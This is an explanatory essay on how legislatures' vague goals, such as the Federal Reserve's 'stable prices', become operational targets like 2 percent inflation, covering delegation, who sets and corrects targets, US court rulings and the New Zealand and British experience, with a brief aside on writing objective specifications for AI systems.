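# How Institutions Turn Vague Public Mandates into Operational Targets

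## Why laws state goals vaguely, and what an operational target is

Legislatures usually give central banks and regulatory agencies their goals in general terms. The institutions have to turn those terms into something measurable before they can act on them or show that they have succeeded. In 1977, for example, Congress wrote the goal of "stable prices" into the Federal Reserve Act. The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, interprets this as inflation of 2 percent a year. Its officials chose that number, which is not in the Act, and the price index they use to measure inflation.

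The law that sets the Federal Reserve's goals leaves much room for interpretation. The Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* requires the central bank to keep money and credit growing in line with the economy's long-run capacity to produce, so as to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". A Federal Reserve page for the general public explains that prices are stable when consumers and businesses can make plans without worrying that costs will rise or fall significantly. In the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026), the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the group of officials that sets interest rates, commits itself to a target of 2 percent for the annual change in the price index for personal consumption expenditures, a broad measure of what households buy. "Stable" evidently means something like "rising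 slowly enough to ignore" rather than "constant", since prices that rise 2 percent every year double in about 35 years.

### From words to action

A mandate is the goal that a law or government gives a public body. The Fed's includes "stable prices". An indicator is the statistic that officials choose to represent the goal, in this case a price index. Setting a value for the indicator produces an operational target, a measurable objective that officials can base decisions on and outsiders can judge them by. A decision rule states what action to take given the target and the current data, for instance "raise the interest rate by half a point whenever inflation is a point too high". A target does not determine the decision rule, so two committees with the same 2 percent inflation target and the same data could set quite different interest rates.

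The whole route has six steps, and the Fed's case runs through them as follows.

1. A goal in words: Congress asks for "stable prices".
2. An authorised interpreter: the FOMC decides what the words mean in practice.
3. An indicator: the annual change in the price index for personal consumption expenditures.
4. A value: 2 percent, over the longer run.
5. A decision rule: the FOMC has none in the strict sense. It lists what it weighs (its goals, the medium-term outlook, the balance of risks) and promises a "balanced approach" when its goals conflict.
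6. A review: the committee intends to revisit its statement each January and to hold a public review of its strategy roughly every five years.

Many mandates never become operational targets. Whoever interprets a mandate decides which parts to act on as well as what the words mean. "Maximum employment" appears in the same sentence of the Act as "stable prices", but the FOMC sets no value for it and looks at a wide range of indicators instead, on the grounds that the maximum can't be measured directly and changes over time, largely because of things monetary policy does not control. "Moderate long-term interest rates" has no number either, because the committee expects them to follow if the public is confident of 2 percent inflation. The committee's statement omits the growth of money and credit, which is what Congress actually told the Fed to maintain.

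### Why legislators leave goals open

For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) asked 137 congressional staff members who draft legislation the same 171 questions, including why statutes are ambiguous. The staff were about equally divided between the parties and between the two chambers. Nearly all of them (99 percent) cited the need for consensus, 93 percent the complexity of the issue, 92 percent lack of time, and 91 percent the wish to leave the decision to an agency. The figures are too close to rank the causes, and the questions covered statutory ambiguity of all kinds, down to the meaning of single technical terms. Still, drafters plainly regard unclear language as an ordinary product of their work, and often as a deliberate one.

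Consensus is the easiest of these reasons to understand, because legislators who disagree about policy can often agree on general wording. This happened to some extent with the Fed's mandate, whose history the Richmond Fed (2011), one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, has recounted. In 1976 Senator Hubert Humphrey complained that the government had "conveniently ignored" the existing employment law. He wanted a statute with more explicit employment goals, government jobs to make up any shortfall, and a larger role for the president in monetary policy. Congress debated proposals more ambitious than the one it passed, and in 1977 settled on the general wording that stands today, which both a senator who wanted guaranteed jobs and one who feared inflation above all could vote for.

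Legislators also know little about the conditions in which others will apply their laws. A full-employment figure that looked sensible in 1977 would have had to stay sensible through several recessions, large changes in who works, and a pandemic. Amending a statute is slow, and any number in it stays until somebody assembles a majority to change it.

Congress also leaves details to agencies because they have technical expertise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), this is perhaps the most important reason Congress has agencies write rules. Of the drafters Gluck and Bressman surveyed, 93 percent said they mean agencies to fill gaps within the agency's own field, and 99 percent said the same of implementation details.

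A less flattering explanation is that vague laws let legislators take credit for supporting clean air and leave the agency to take the blame when it later closes a factory. Robinson (2013), in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions*, made a related economic argument that Congress fails to strike the right level of clarity because it does not bear the full costs of unclear statutes, which fall on courts, litigants and private parties. The drafters' own testimony is evidence against avoiding blame as a motive. Only 28 percent said that they intend agencies to settle major policy questions, and more than 60 percent held that such questions belong to Congress. But staff members have little reason to tell an interviewer that their employers dodge responsibility, and one did concede that "sometimes you have to punt". Whatever the drafters intend, the Federal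 Reserve Act leaves open a major economic question, which is what the inflation rate should be.

### Operational and non-operational goals

James March and Herbert Simon gave the classic statement of the distinction between operational and non-operational goals in their 1958 book *Organizations*. A goal is operational if people can tell whether a given action brings it closer. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, traced the idea to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. Their heads appeared to agree on the recreation programme's purpose, and neither seemed to be after the other's territory, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between physical upkeep and play supervision. By standard economic reasoning, they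 should have compared what an extra dollar achieved in each use, but nobody could measure what a playground produced. One administrator saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance.

Simon concluded that when an organisation cannot connect its goal to actions, its members judge decisions by subordinate goals that they can connect to actions. The original goal does not determine which subordinate goals they use, so the choice depends on what the decision-makers know, where they sit in the organisation and, sometimes, what suits them. Simon and a colleague later found the same thing among business executives who had all read the same case history. Those from sales and accounting saw a sales problem, while those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation.

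Writing on public administration often uses a slightly different definition. DiIulio (1993), in *Measuring Performance When There Is No Bottom Line*, calls a goal operational if one can compare the desired state of affairs "unambiguously" with the actual one, a definition he credits to the political scientist James Q. Wilson. "Doubling the rate of inmate participation in prison industry programs" is operational in this sense, but "reforming criminals" is not. A warden could double participation without reforming anyone. The same problem arises with any proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the thing they care about.

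The difference between the two definitions matters for central banks. By DiIulio's test, the 2 percent goal is fully operational, since anyone can look up inflation and compare. By March and Simon's, it is operational only to the extent that the Fed understands how interest rates affect prices. The FOMC uses both tests in its reasoning. It holds that it can set a number for inflation because monetary policy is the main determinant of inflation in the long run. It declines to set one for employment because the maximum is neither measurable nor mainly determined by monetary policy.

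Some agencies have turned a vague mandate into operational targets without relying on a single headline number. The Federal Bureau of Prisons was told to punish, deter, incapacitate and rehabilitate, goals that conflict with one another and that no statistic captures. Norman Carlson, its director from 1970 to 1987, ran it on three criteria: safety, humanity and opportunity. Staff could link each criterion to things they could observe, such as assaults and escapes for safety, food and clean quarters for humanity, and reading classes and job training for opportunity. DiIulio thinks this helped the bureau cope when its prisoner population doubled between 1983 and 1992. The approach was a real success, though two of the four original goals, punishment and deterrence, have no obvious place in it.

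Wilson was more doubtful about the police. A companion essay, *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993), points out that a city's murder rate depends on much besides its police, so they may not be responsible when it rises or falls. A department can more easily count response times, arrests and the share of cases it clears, but these measures describe its own activity and may have no connection with public order. Wilson proposed measuring on a smaller scale by choosing a neighbourhood, counting the drug dealers and aggressive panhandlers, surveying the residents, and repeating the count and survey after the police have tried something. The indicator then has a fair chance of responding to what the institution does.

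### The trouble with delegating

A legislature that leaves an agency to turn a vague goal into an operational target faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal (here Congress) relies on an agent (the agency) whose aims may differ from its own and who knows more about the work. Congress delegates largely because the agency knows more, but that same gap in knowledge makes it hard for Congress to check the result.

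*Analysis of Bureaucratic Behavior* (Stockfisch, 1976) summarises the harshest version of the theory and the criticisms of it. In this version, officials try to enlarge their budgets. They lose some of their interest in finding out how their bureau turns money into results, because outsiders could use that knowledge to cut its funds. They also discover that they can steer an analytical model by choosing its data. Budget-seeking is a crude account of why people work for governments, but the point about information does not depend on that account. An agency that compiles the statistic by which others judge it can influence how well it appears to perform. The Fed lacks this advantage with inflation because a separate agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, produces the price index.

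Congress sometimes responds by writing more precisely. One drafter told Gluck and Bressman that a 2008 consumer safety law left the responsible agency little ambiguity to work with because its drafters knew of the agency's problems. But precision is hard to achieve, and the theory of incomplete contracts explains why. An incomplete contract does not settle what the parties must do in every circumstance, because nobody can foresee all the circumstances and it isn't practical to write them all down. Employment is the standard case. In Simon's example, an employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary does not much mind which. It therefore suits both to agree on a general duty now and leave the particulars until the need arises.

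A mandate is roughly this kind of contract. Simon's explanation relies on the employer's uncertainty and the employee's indifference, but only the uncertainty carries over easily to government. Officials at a central bank or an environmental agency are seldom indifferent about how they fill in the details of a mandate, because they have professional convictions and the industries they regulate have lawyers who can challenge their decisions.

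An AI system with a broad government objective raises the same problem of translation, because somebody must write its objective specification: the instructions, scores or rewards that tell it what to pursue. Developers already write detailed specifications of how their models should behave, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes, and these guide the staff who train and evaluate the models. But 

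 such systems usually receive the immediate request without the reason behind it, as Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out, which leaves little to go on where the specification runs out.

### How central banks and US agencies act

A central bank works mainly through a short-term interest rate. The Fed sets a target range for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. When that rate rises, other borrowing becomes more expensive, households and firms put off purchases, employers hire less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. A cut has the opposite effects. These effects take time, so the Fed has to consider where it expects inflation to be as well as its current level. Such expectations can be badly wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal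 Reserve's Mandate* (2026), the Fed's leaders projected in June 2021 that inflation would be between 1.6 and 2.5 percent in 2022, but it was 6.6 percent.

The Fed also has one main tool for two goals. This is usually not a problem, because a recession tends to bring high unemployment and low inflation, and a lower interest rate helps with both. But when unemployment and inflation are both high, any change in the rate that helps with one makes the other worse, and the mandate's wording gives neither priority.

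Regulatory agencies act by writing binding rules. LSU Law's *Notice-and-Comment Rule Making* gives the example of Congress telling the Food and Drug Administration to prevent the sale of food packed under "insanitary" conditions. The agency may then have to decide how many insect parts to allow in a pound of butter.

Agencies usually make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and may change its proposal. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and its answers to the comments. The rule usually cannot take effect until at least 30 days later. For most agencies, the White House also reviews significant rules before publication, and for the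 most costly ones it expects an analysis showing that the benefits justify the costs.

People harmed by the rule can then challenge it in court. Judges may strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded the powers Congress gave it, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. The limit on fine-particle pollution, which stands in for the words "protect the public health", was set through such a procedure. The FOMC adopted its 2 percent inflation goal without one, in a statement it issued in January 2012.

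## Who sets the target and who can correct it

The FOMC could set its 2 percent goal itself because Congress had neither chosen a number nor reserved the choice for anyone else. In Britain the finance minister chooses the number, and in Canada the central bank and the government must agree on it. The economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer introduced the usual terms for these differences in a 1994 paper. A central bank has goal independence if it chooses its own objective, and instrument independence if it decides how to pursue an objective, which mostly means setting interest rates without asking the government. They concluded that a central bank should have instrument independence but not goal independence.

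Goal independence is a matter of degree. Congress told the Fed to pursue stable prices, but "stable prices" could mean inflation of zero or of 4 percent, and these would affect borrowers, savers and the unemployed quite differently. Whoever interprets the phrase therefore has much of the power to set the goal.

### Four ways to set an inflation target

The central banks in the table all have instrument independence, but they differ in who sets the numerical target and in what a government can do when it disagrees with the bank.

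| | Who chooses the number | When it can change | Government's power to override the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand (1989 Act) | Finance minister and governor, by agreement | Whenever they sign a new agreement | Cabinet can substitute another goal by public order, for up to 12 months |
| United Kingdom | Chancellor of the Exchequer | At least once a year | Treasury can give directions in extreme economic circumstances |
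| Canada | Government and central bank, jointly | Every five years | Finance minister can issue a published directive |
| Euro area | European Central Bank (ECB) | Whenever the ECB decides | None |
| United States | FOMC | Whenever the FOMC decides | None, short of a new law |

New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 gave the central bank one goal, stability in the general level of prices, and required the minister and the governor to set a numerical target for it in a published agreement. Their first agreement, in March 1990, set a target of 0 to 2 percent inflation, a range chosen with little formal analysis. The governor was then free to set policy but could be dismissed for inadequate performance under the agreement. Underlying inflation rose above 2 percent in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, stayed in office. In December 1996 the bank and a new coalition government widened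 the range to 0 to 3 percent. Parliament has since given the minister the choice of target. It also added employment as a goal in 2018 and removed it in 2023.

In Britain, the Bank of England Act 1998 makes price stability the Bank's goal and leaves the Treasury to define it. The chancellor does so in an annual letter called the remit, which since December 2003 has set a target of 2 percent inflation, measured by the consumer price index. A committee at the Bank sets interest rates to meet that target. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write the chancellor an open letter explaining why, what the committee is doing about it, and when inflation should return to the target.

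The Bank of Canada and the government choose the country's inflation target together. In their previous agreement, the Bank of Canada (2021) and the government acknowledged joint responsibility for achieving the target and promoting "maximum sustainable employment". They announced the latest renewal on November 5, 2026. According to the Bank's *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework*, it runs from January 2027 to December 2031 and keeps the target at 2 percent, the midpoint of a 1 to 3 percent range. In the new joint statement, the Bank of Canada (2026) and the government justify low and predictable inflation as protection against large increases in the cost of living.

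Shortly before the renewal, inflation had reached 3.1 percent in September, just outside the range, and on October 28 the bank had raised its interest rate for the first time in more than three years, according to The Canadian Press' *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (2026). The agreement doesn't specify how the bank should respond. The Bank of Canada's *Canada’s monetary policy framework in a world of supply-driven trade-offs* (2026) explains that it also leaves some room over how long inflation may take to return to 2 percent. A finance minister who objected could issue a directive but would have to publish it, and no minister has ever issued one.

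The ECB and the Fed define their own numerical targets. The treaties of the European Union make price stability the ECB's primary objective but don't define it. The ECB's Governing Council has defined it three times, in 1998, 2003 and 2021, without needing anyone's consent. The two banks have much the same freedom to choose, but elected politicians would find the ECB's choice far harder to undo. Changing the treaty would take the agreement of all 27 member states, whereas Congress could replace the Fed's number by passing an ordinary law.

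### What American law leaves to an agency

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but Congress can let an agency decide something as important as the permitted level of air pollution. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate a decision if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever makes it. This test is easy to pass. The Court has struck down statutes for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935.

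*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) shows how little guidance a law has to give the agency that sets a target. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits "requisite to protect the public health". A lower court accepted that the EPA had considered sensible factors, but it could find no principle to explain why, for a pollutant that does some harm at every level above zero, the agency had chosen one limit and not a slightly lower one. It sent the limits back so that the agency could devise a principle of its own.

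The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency cannot make an unconstitutional statute constitutional by adopting its own limits, because choosing those limits would itself be an exercise of the forbidden power. But the Court found this statute constitutional as written. It read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and held that Congress did not have to say how much harm is too much. The EPA could therefore choose the number, though the same decision barred it from considering costs.

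*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) extended this reasoning to money. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. The challengers wanted a numerical cap, which the Court refused to require, 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum, and pointed out that requiring a number would allow an absurdly high cap but forbid a verbal limit that actually constrained the agency. Congress can therefore keep writing vague mandates and leaving agencies to set the numbers.

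Agencies now have less say over what statutes mean. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges now interpret the statute themselves and give the agency's view as much weight as its reasoning merits. The Court rejected the presumption that Congress means for agencies to resolve ambiguities in statutes, which is hard to reconcile with what most drafters told Gluck and Bressman they intended.

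*Loper Bright* leaves agencies more freedom than its reputation suggests. Where Congress has granted an agency discretion, for instance by using words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", judges decide the limits of that discretion and check that the agency gave reasons for its choices within them. If a statute told an agency to hold "hazardous dust" to a "reasonable" level, judges would decide whether flour counts as hazardous dust, but the agency would still decide how many micrograms are reasonable. In most regulation, the dispute is over the level.

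### Who can dismiss the interpreters

A mandate's meaning also depends on who holds the office. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot require the president to have cause for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to impose that requirement. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. It counted issuing binding regulations, deciding cases in-house and suing private parties as executive power. The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal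 Protections* (2026).

This changes little at the EPA, whose head the president could already dismiss. It matters for bodies such as the National Labor Relations Board, whose members could once keep to a reading of their statute that the White House disliked. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, and the three dissenters agreed that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers without protecting their members from dismissal. To take those powers back, Congress might need enough votes to override a veto. A smaller step would be to require a commission to act by supermajority, so that one party's members could not act alone, but the Congressional Research Service warns that this could slow an agency or leave it unable to act.

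The Fed is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Court upheld the rule that a president may remove Fed governors only for cause. President Trump had tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025 over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. The majority traced the Fed's independence to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept at a distance from politicians, and held that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to answer the charge. It only partly defined "cause." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority found the government's definition too lenient and Cook's too strict. It wanted a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely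 it relates to a governor's duties.

Whether Cook's conduct meets that threshold is still undecided. The White House has set up a three-member committee, including the president's chief economic adviser, to consider the allegation. The administration has scheduled the hearing for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Cook declined in November to appear before the committee, and her lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook argues that the president really wants lower borrowing costs.

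The dispute matters for the inflation target because the seven governors hold a majority of the FOMC's twelve votes. A president who could replace them at will could appoint people willing to read "stable prices" as 4 percent inflation, without Congress having to amend the Act. A British chancellor who wanted 4 percent would have to put it in the remit and defend it. Protection from dismissal therefore matters more where an institution defines its own goal.

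In making the exception, the Court wrote that Congress may not give the Fed further regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy", as the law firm Jones Day (2026) reports. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, asked whether all the Fed's existing regulatory powers would meet this standard. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the general rule. The majority relied on history, but did not explain how far the Fed could depart from the First and Second Banks before that history no longer justified the exception.

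### Do the correction devices work?

Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, wrote the first British open letter in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1 percent. By February 2012 he had written fourteen, the last nine at three-month intervals. The Bank kept its interest rate at 0.5 percent throughout the period of those nine letters, and in October 2011, with inflation at about 5 percent, it resumed buying bonds to stimulate the economy. King's letters blamed temporary causes such as a rise in sales tax, and the chancellor accepted the explanation. King was broadly right, since inflation fell below 3 percent in the middle of 2012.

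The Bank had to give its reasons publicly in the letters, which is useful, but it is hard to point to an interest-rate decision that the letters changed. The Bank raised rates steeply in 2022, when inflation passed 10 percent, but so did the Fed and the ECB, which write no such letters.

Hearings have a similar weakness, because legislators would still need to pass a law to control the number. The Fed's chair testifies to Congress twice a year, and the current chair, Kevin Warsh, first appeared before the House Committee on Financial Services as chair in July 2026. *Fed Chair Warsh delivers House testimony* (Williams and Campbell, 2026) reports that he said the Fed had no tolerance for elevated inflation. Legislators can quote such statements back to the chair later.

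Central banks often exclude the target number from their scheduled reviews in advance. This limits the apparent advantage of a scheduled review, which is that it makes somebody reopen the question whether or not anything has gone wrong. Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada's governor, announced in August 2025, more than a year before the scheduled renewal, that the bank would not review its 2 percent target. He said this was because the target had helped to anchor expectations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada Governor will not review 2% inflation target next year* (2025). The bank's researchers instead studied how to respond to supply shocks, how to measure underlying inflation, and how housing costs feed into prices. The Fed likewise ruled out changing its 2 percent goal before its reviews of 2019–20 and 2025.

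There is a reasonable defence of this. The Bank of Canada's *Consulting with Canadians on the monetary policy framework* notes that inflation stayed around 2 percent for the 25 years before the pandemic, and if a bank openly considers a 3 percent target every five years, people may start to expect 3 percent inflation. But a review on those terms can correct only how the bank pursues the target. Reviews can go further, as the ECB's did in 2021 when it replaced the aim of "below, but close to, 2%" with a plain 2 percent, though that review came 18 years after the previous one.

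Regulators, by contrast, struggle to get the review done at all. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air-quality limits every five years. The EPA completed its reviews for particle pollution in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, which were ten, nine, six and eight years after the previous ones, so it missed the deadline every time. Environmental groups and states sued over the delays, and courts enforced the schedules for the 1997 and 2012 decisions. Deadlines evidently change an agency's behaviour when somebody can sue over them.

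Courts also give expert committees' advice more force. A panel of outside scientists advises the EPA on its limits, and the agency must explain any important departure from the advice. In 2006 the EPA kept an annual limit on fine particles that was looser than the panel had recommended. A federal appeals court found the explanation inadequate and sent the limit back to the agency, which tightened it in 2012. But the agency appoints the panel's members and can dismiss them, as it did with all of them in January 2025.

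Courts seldom review central banks' targets. In 1929 an American appeals court declined to review the Fed's discount rates and bond trading, reasoning that judicial review would be an unthinkable burden on a banking system, and judges have mostly stayed out of such decisions since. Germany's Constitutional Court did step in, ruling in May 2020 that the ECB had not shown that it properly weighed the side effects of its government bond purchases. The ECB released internal documents to the German authorities, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. Like King's letters, the ruling gave outsiders more of the reasoning but did not change the policy.

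### Whether unelected officials should choose

The democratic objection to letting an institution define its own target is that the choice is partly political. Unexpectedly high inflation helps people with fixed-rate debts and hurts people with savings. A higher target also gives a central bank more room to cut interest rates in a recession, which might save some jobs, but it means faster price rises for everyone in ordinary years. Economists can estimate these effects but have no special standing to say whose interests should prevail.

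Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed conditions for handing a policy to an independent agency in the 2018 book *Unelected Power*. In outline, they are:

- legislators can state the goal clearly enough to monitor whether the agency meets it;
- the public's preferences about the goal are fairly stable;
- politicians would have trouble committing themselves to it;
- the agency's tools can be expected to work, and there are experts outside it who can judge their use;
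- the agency does not have to make large choices about distribution or society's values;
- the legislature is able to oversee the agency.

Monetary policy with a target set by an elected government does fairly well on this list. A target the institution sets for itself does worse, because legislators haven't specified the part of the goal they would need to monitor it. An independent regulator with a mandate to protect health does worse still, because deciding how much illness to accept is a question of values. This is a reason to leave such decisions to an agency whose head answers to the president, as the EPA's does, but it doesn't show that the president will decide them well.

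Defenders of central bank independence rely mostly on the condition about commitment. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon later applied it to inflation. In a simple version, let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expect, and π* the rate everyone would like. A government can briefly raise employment by producing more inflation than people expect, and it values this at b per point of surprise. It therefore wants to minimise

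½(π − π*)² − b(π − πᵉ).

Once people have formed their expectations and signed their wage contracts, πᵉ is fixed and the government's best choice is π = π* + b. But people can work this out beforehand, so they expect π* + b. Because nobody is surprised, employment does not rise, and inflation is b higher than anyone wanted. A government that could bind itself to π* would do better, and one way to do this is to give control of the interest rate to somebody who is not tempted to exceed it.

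This is a good argument for instrument independence. It supports goal independence only if a government that controlled the target would use it to give in to the same temptation, for example by raising π* shortly before an election. There is little evidence of that. When the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, it kept control of the target, and bond markets' expected inflation still fell. Chancellors have been free to change the 2 percent target every year since 2003, but none has. New Zealand's governments have changed their target several times without a return to the double-digit inflation of the 1980s.

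Publishing the target probably does much to deter ministers from changing it for political gain. A minister can quietly press a governor for lower interest rates, but a minister who raises a published target has to announce that prices will be allowed to rise faster, and bond investors will demand higher interest as soon as they believe it. Fixed terms like Canada's add a delay that makes an election-year change harder still. The British and Canadian evidence is incomplete because both governments have so far wanted roughly the same target as their central banks, so neither arrangement has been through a serious disagreement about it.

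## How "stable prices" became 2 percent

In one sentence of its January 2012 statement, the FOMC settled four questions that the words "stable prices" leave open. It chose consumer prices over other prices, one consumer price index over another, 2 percent inflation over 0 or 4 percent, and a single number over a range. Other central banks with almost identically worded mandates have answered some of these questions differently.

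### Which prices, and which index

The Federal Reserve Act does not specify which prices should be stable. The prices of labor, wheat, shares and houses often change at different rates. American house prices rose by more than 80 percent between 2000 and 2006, while consumer prices rose by about a fifth. Central banks settled on consumer prices partly because most people earn money to buy consumer goods and services, and partly because statistical offices already published a consumer index every month. American statistical agencies treat a house as an investment and leave its price out of their consumer indexes. They count only the cost of living in it, measured by the rent a tenant pays or an owner would pay for the same home.

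The United States has two main measures of consumer prices. The consumer price index (CPI) covers what urban households pay out of their own pockets. The index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Fed uses, also covers what others buy for them, such as medical care paid for by an employer's insurance or Medicare. Housing therefore makes up about a third of the CPI but only about a sixth of the PCE index, while medical care counts for more in the PCE index. The PCE index also adjusts faster when people change what they buy. Since 2000, CPI inflation has usually been three or four tenths of a percentage point higher than PCE inflation, so the Fed's 2 percent goal is equivalent to about 2.3 or 2.4 percent on the better-known CPI.

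Britain shows how much the choice of price index can matter. In December 2003 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, replaced a target of 2.5 percent on an older retail price index with one of 2 percent on the consumer price index. Despite the lower number, the new target was slightly looser, because inflation was usually much higher on the older index. Inflation at the time was about 2.5 percent on the old index and about 1.3 percent on the new one, so the switch alone took the Bank of England from on target to well below it.

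### New Zealand's 0 to 2 percent

The first numerical inflation target grew out of a television interview. By March 1988, inflation in New Zealand was falling into single figures for almost the first time in 15 years. Roger Douglas, the finance minister, feared that the public would expect the Reserve Bank to settle for 5 to 7 percent. On April 1, as Brash (2008) recalls in *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation*, Douglas told an interviewer that he was thinking of genuine price stability, "around 0, or 0 to 1%".

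Officials then had to turn the remark into a target, and there are two accounts of how they arrived at a range of 0 to 2 percent. According to Marginal Revolution's *How New Zealand invented inflation targeting*, an extract from a magazine history, the Reserve Bank took Douglas's upper figure of 1 percent and added a point because the consumer price index overstated inflation. Brash, who became governor that September, remembers starting from true inflation of zero, adding a point for measurement error, and then allowing a point either way because monetary policy is imprecise. In his version the Bank was aiming for 1 percent on the index, which meant no true inflation, whereas in the other the correction raised only the ceiling and the Bank preferred no part of the range. Michael Reddell, who headed the Bank's monetary policy unit, said officials had settled on the range "more by osmosis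 than by ministerial sign-off", which may be why the recollections differ.

The deadline was set just as informally. In mid-1989, Brash thought the Bank could get inflation below 2 percent by the year to March 1993. The finance minister asked whether the end of 1992 might be feasible, because he liked the sound of "0 to 2 by '92". The Bank reached the target a year early, which surprised many of its staff.

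McDermott and Williams, in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, describe the original range as primarily a communications device for convincing people that the government would keep fighting inflation. The range proved too narrow. In June 1995, bad weather raised fruit and vegetable prices and took inflation to 2.2 percent. The Bank concluded that it could stay within so small a range only by causing undesirably large swings in the rest of the economy. It was comfortable with widening the range to 0 to 3 percent in 1996.

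The next change, in 2002, followed complaints from politicians and industry that the Bank was holding back growth by aiming for too little inflation. The Bank replied that monetary policy has little influence on long-run growth, and that it had found no clear evidence that 2 percent inflation would be better or worse for growth than 1.5 percent. The new agreement raised the bottom of the range to 1 percent anyway. The midpoint had risen from 1 to 1.5 to 2 percent in six years, while the statutory goal stayed the same. Measurement error cannot explain the increase, since nobody thought the index had become twice as inaccurate.

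### Why the number is above zero

Economists give two main technical reasons for aiming above zero. One is that price indexes tend to overstate inflation. Suppose a family buys 5 kilos of beef and 5 kilos of chicken a month, both at $10 a kilo, for $100. If beef rises to $12, the same basket costs $110, and a fixed-basket index shows 10 percent inflation. But if the family is just as happy with 3 kilos of beef and 7 of chicken, it can keep its standard of living for $106, so its true inflation rate is no more than 6 percent. Statisticians also struggle to allow for new products and improvements in old ones. If a phone costs 4 percent more than last year's and is 4 percent better, its price has not really risen.

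In December 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the CPI overstated American inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Statisticians have since corrected part of the error, and David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd, economists at the Fed, put it at about 0.9 points in 2003. If the overstatement is about a point, zero measured inflation means prices are really falling by about 1 percent a year, and a central bank that wants true stability should aim for measured inflation of about 1 percent.

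That still leaves the target one percentage point short of 2 percent. The usual reason for adding the last point is that central banks need room to cut interest rates in a recession. Cash pays no interest, so customers can withdraw banknotes if a bank charges them much for holding deposits. Some central banks have set rates below zero, but only slightly. Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is roughly the stated rate minus the inflation they expect. Suppose the real rate is normally 1 percent and people expect the central bank to hit its target.

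| Inflation target | Normal interest rate | Points the bank can cut before reaching zero | Lowest possible real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 percent | 1 | 0 percent |
| 2 percent | 3 percent | 3 | −2 percent |
| 4 percent | 5 percent | 5 | −4 percent |

The Fed cut its rate by five points or more in the downturns that began in 2001 and 2007. On the table's figures, a target of zero would have left it very little room to cut, and even a target of 2 percent would not have left enough for cuts that large. But this result depends heavily on the normal real rate, which nobody can observe directly. If that rate is 3 percent, a target of zero leaves as much room as the table shows for a target of 2 percent.

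### Greenspan and Yellen, July 1996

The FOMC discussed its long-run goal at length on July 2 and 3, 1996, when consumer price inflation was a little under 3 percent. Alfred Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, argued for going all the way to price stability, while Janet Yellen, then a Fed governor, argued for 2 percent.

Yellen's main argument was about wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, because workers resent it. At 2 percent inflation, a struggling firm can lower its wages by 2 percent relative to prices by freezing pay for a year. Without inflation, it has to cut pay or dismiss people, so a little inflation should mean less unemployment. Yellen also mentioned that inflation lets real interest rates go below zero in a recession.

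Alan Greenspan, the chairman, defined prices as stable when the changes people expect in them do not alter the decisions of businesses or households. Yellen asked for a number, and Greenspan said zero, "if inflation is properly measured". Yellen answered that, with inflation improperly measured, heading towards 2 percent would be a good idea.

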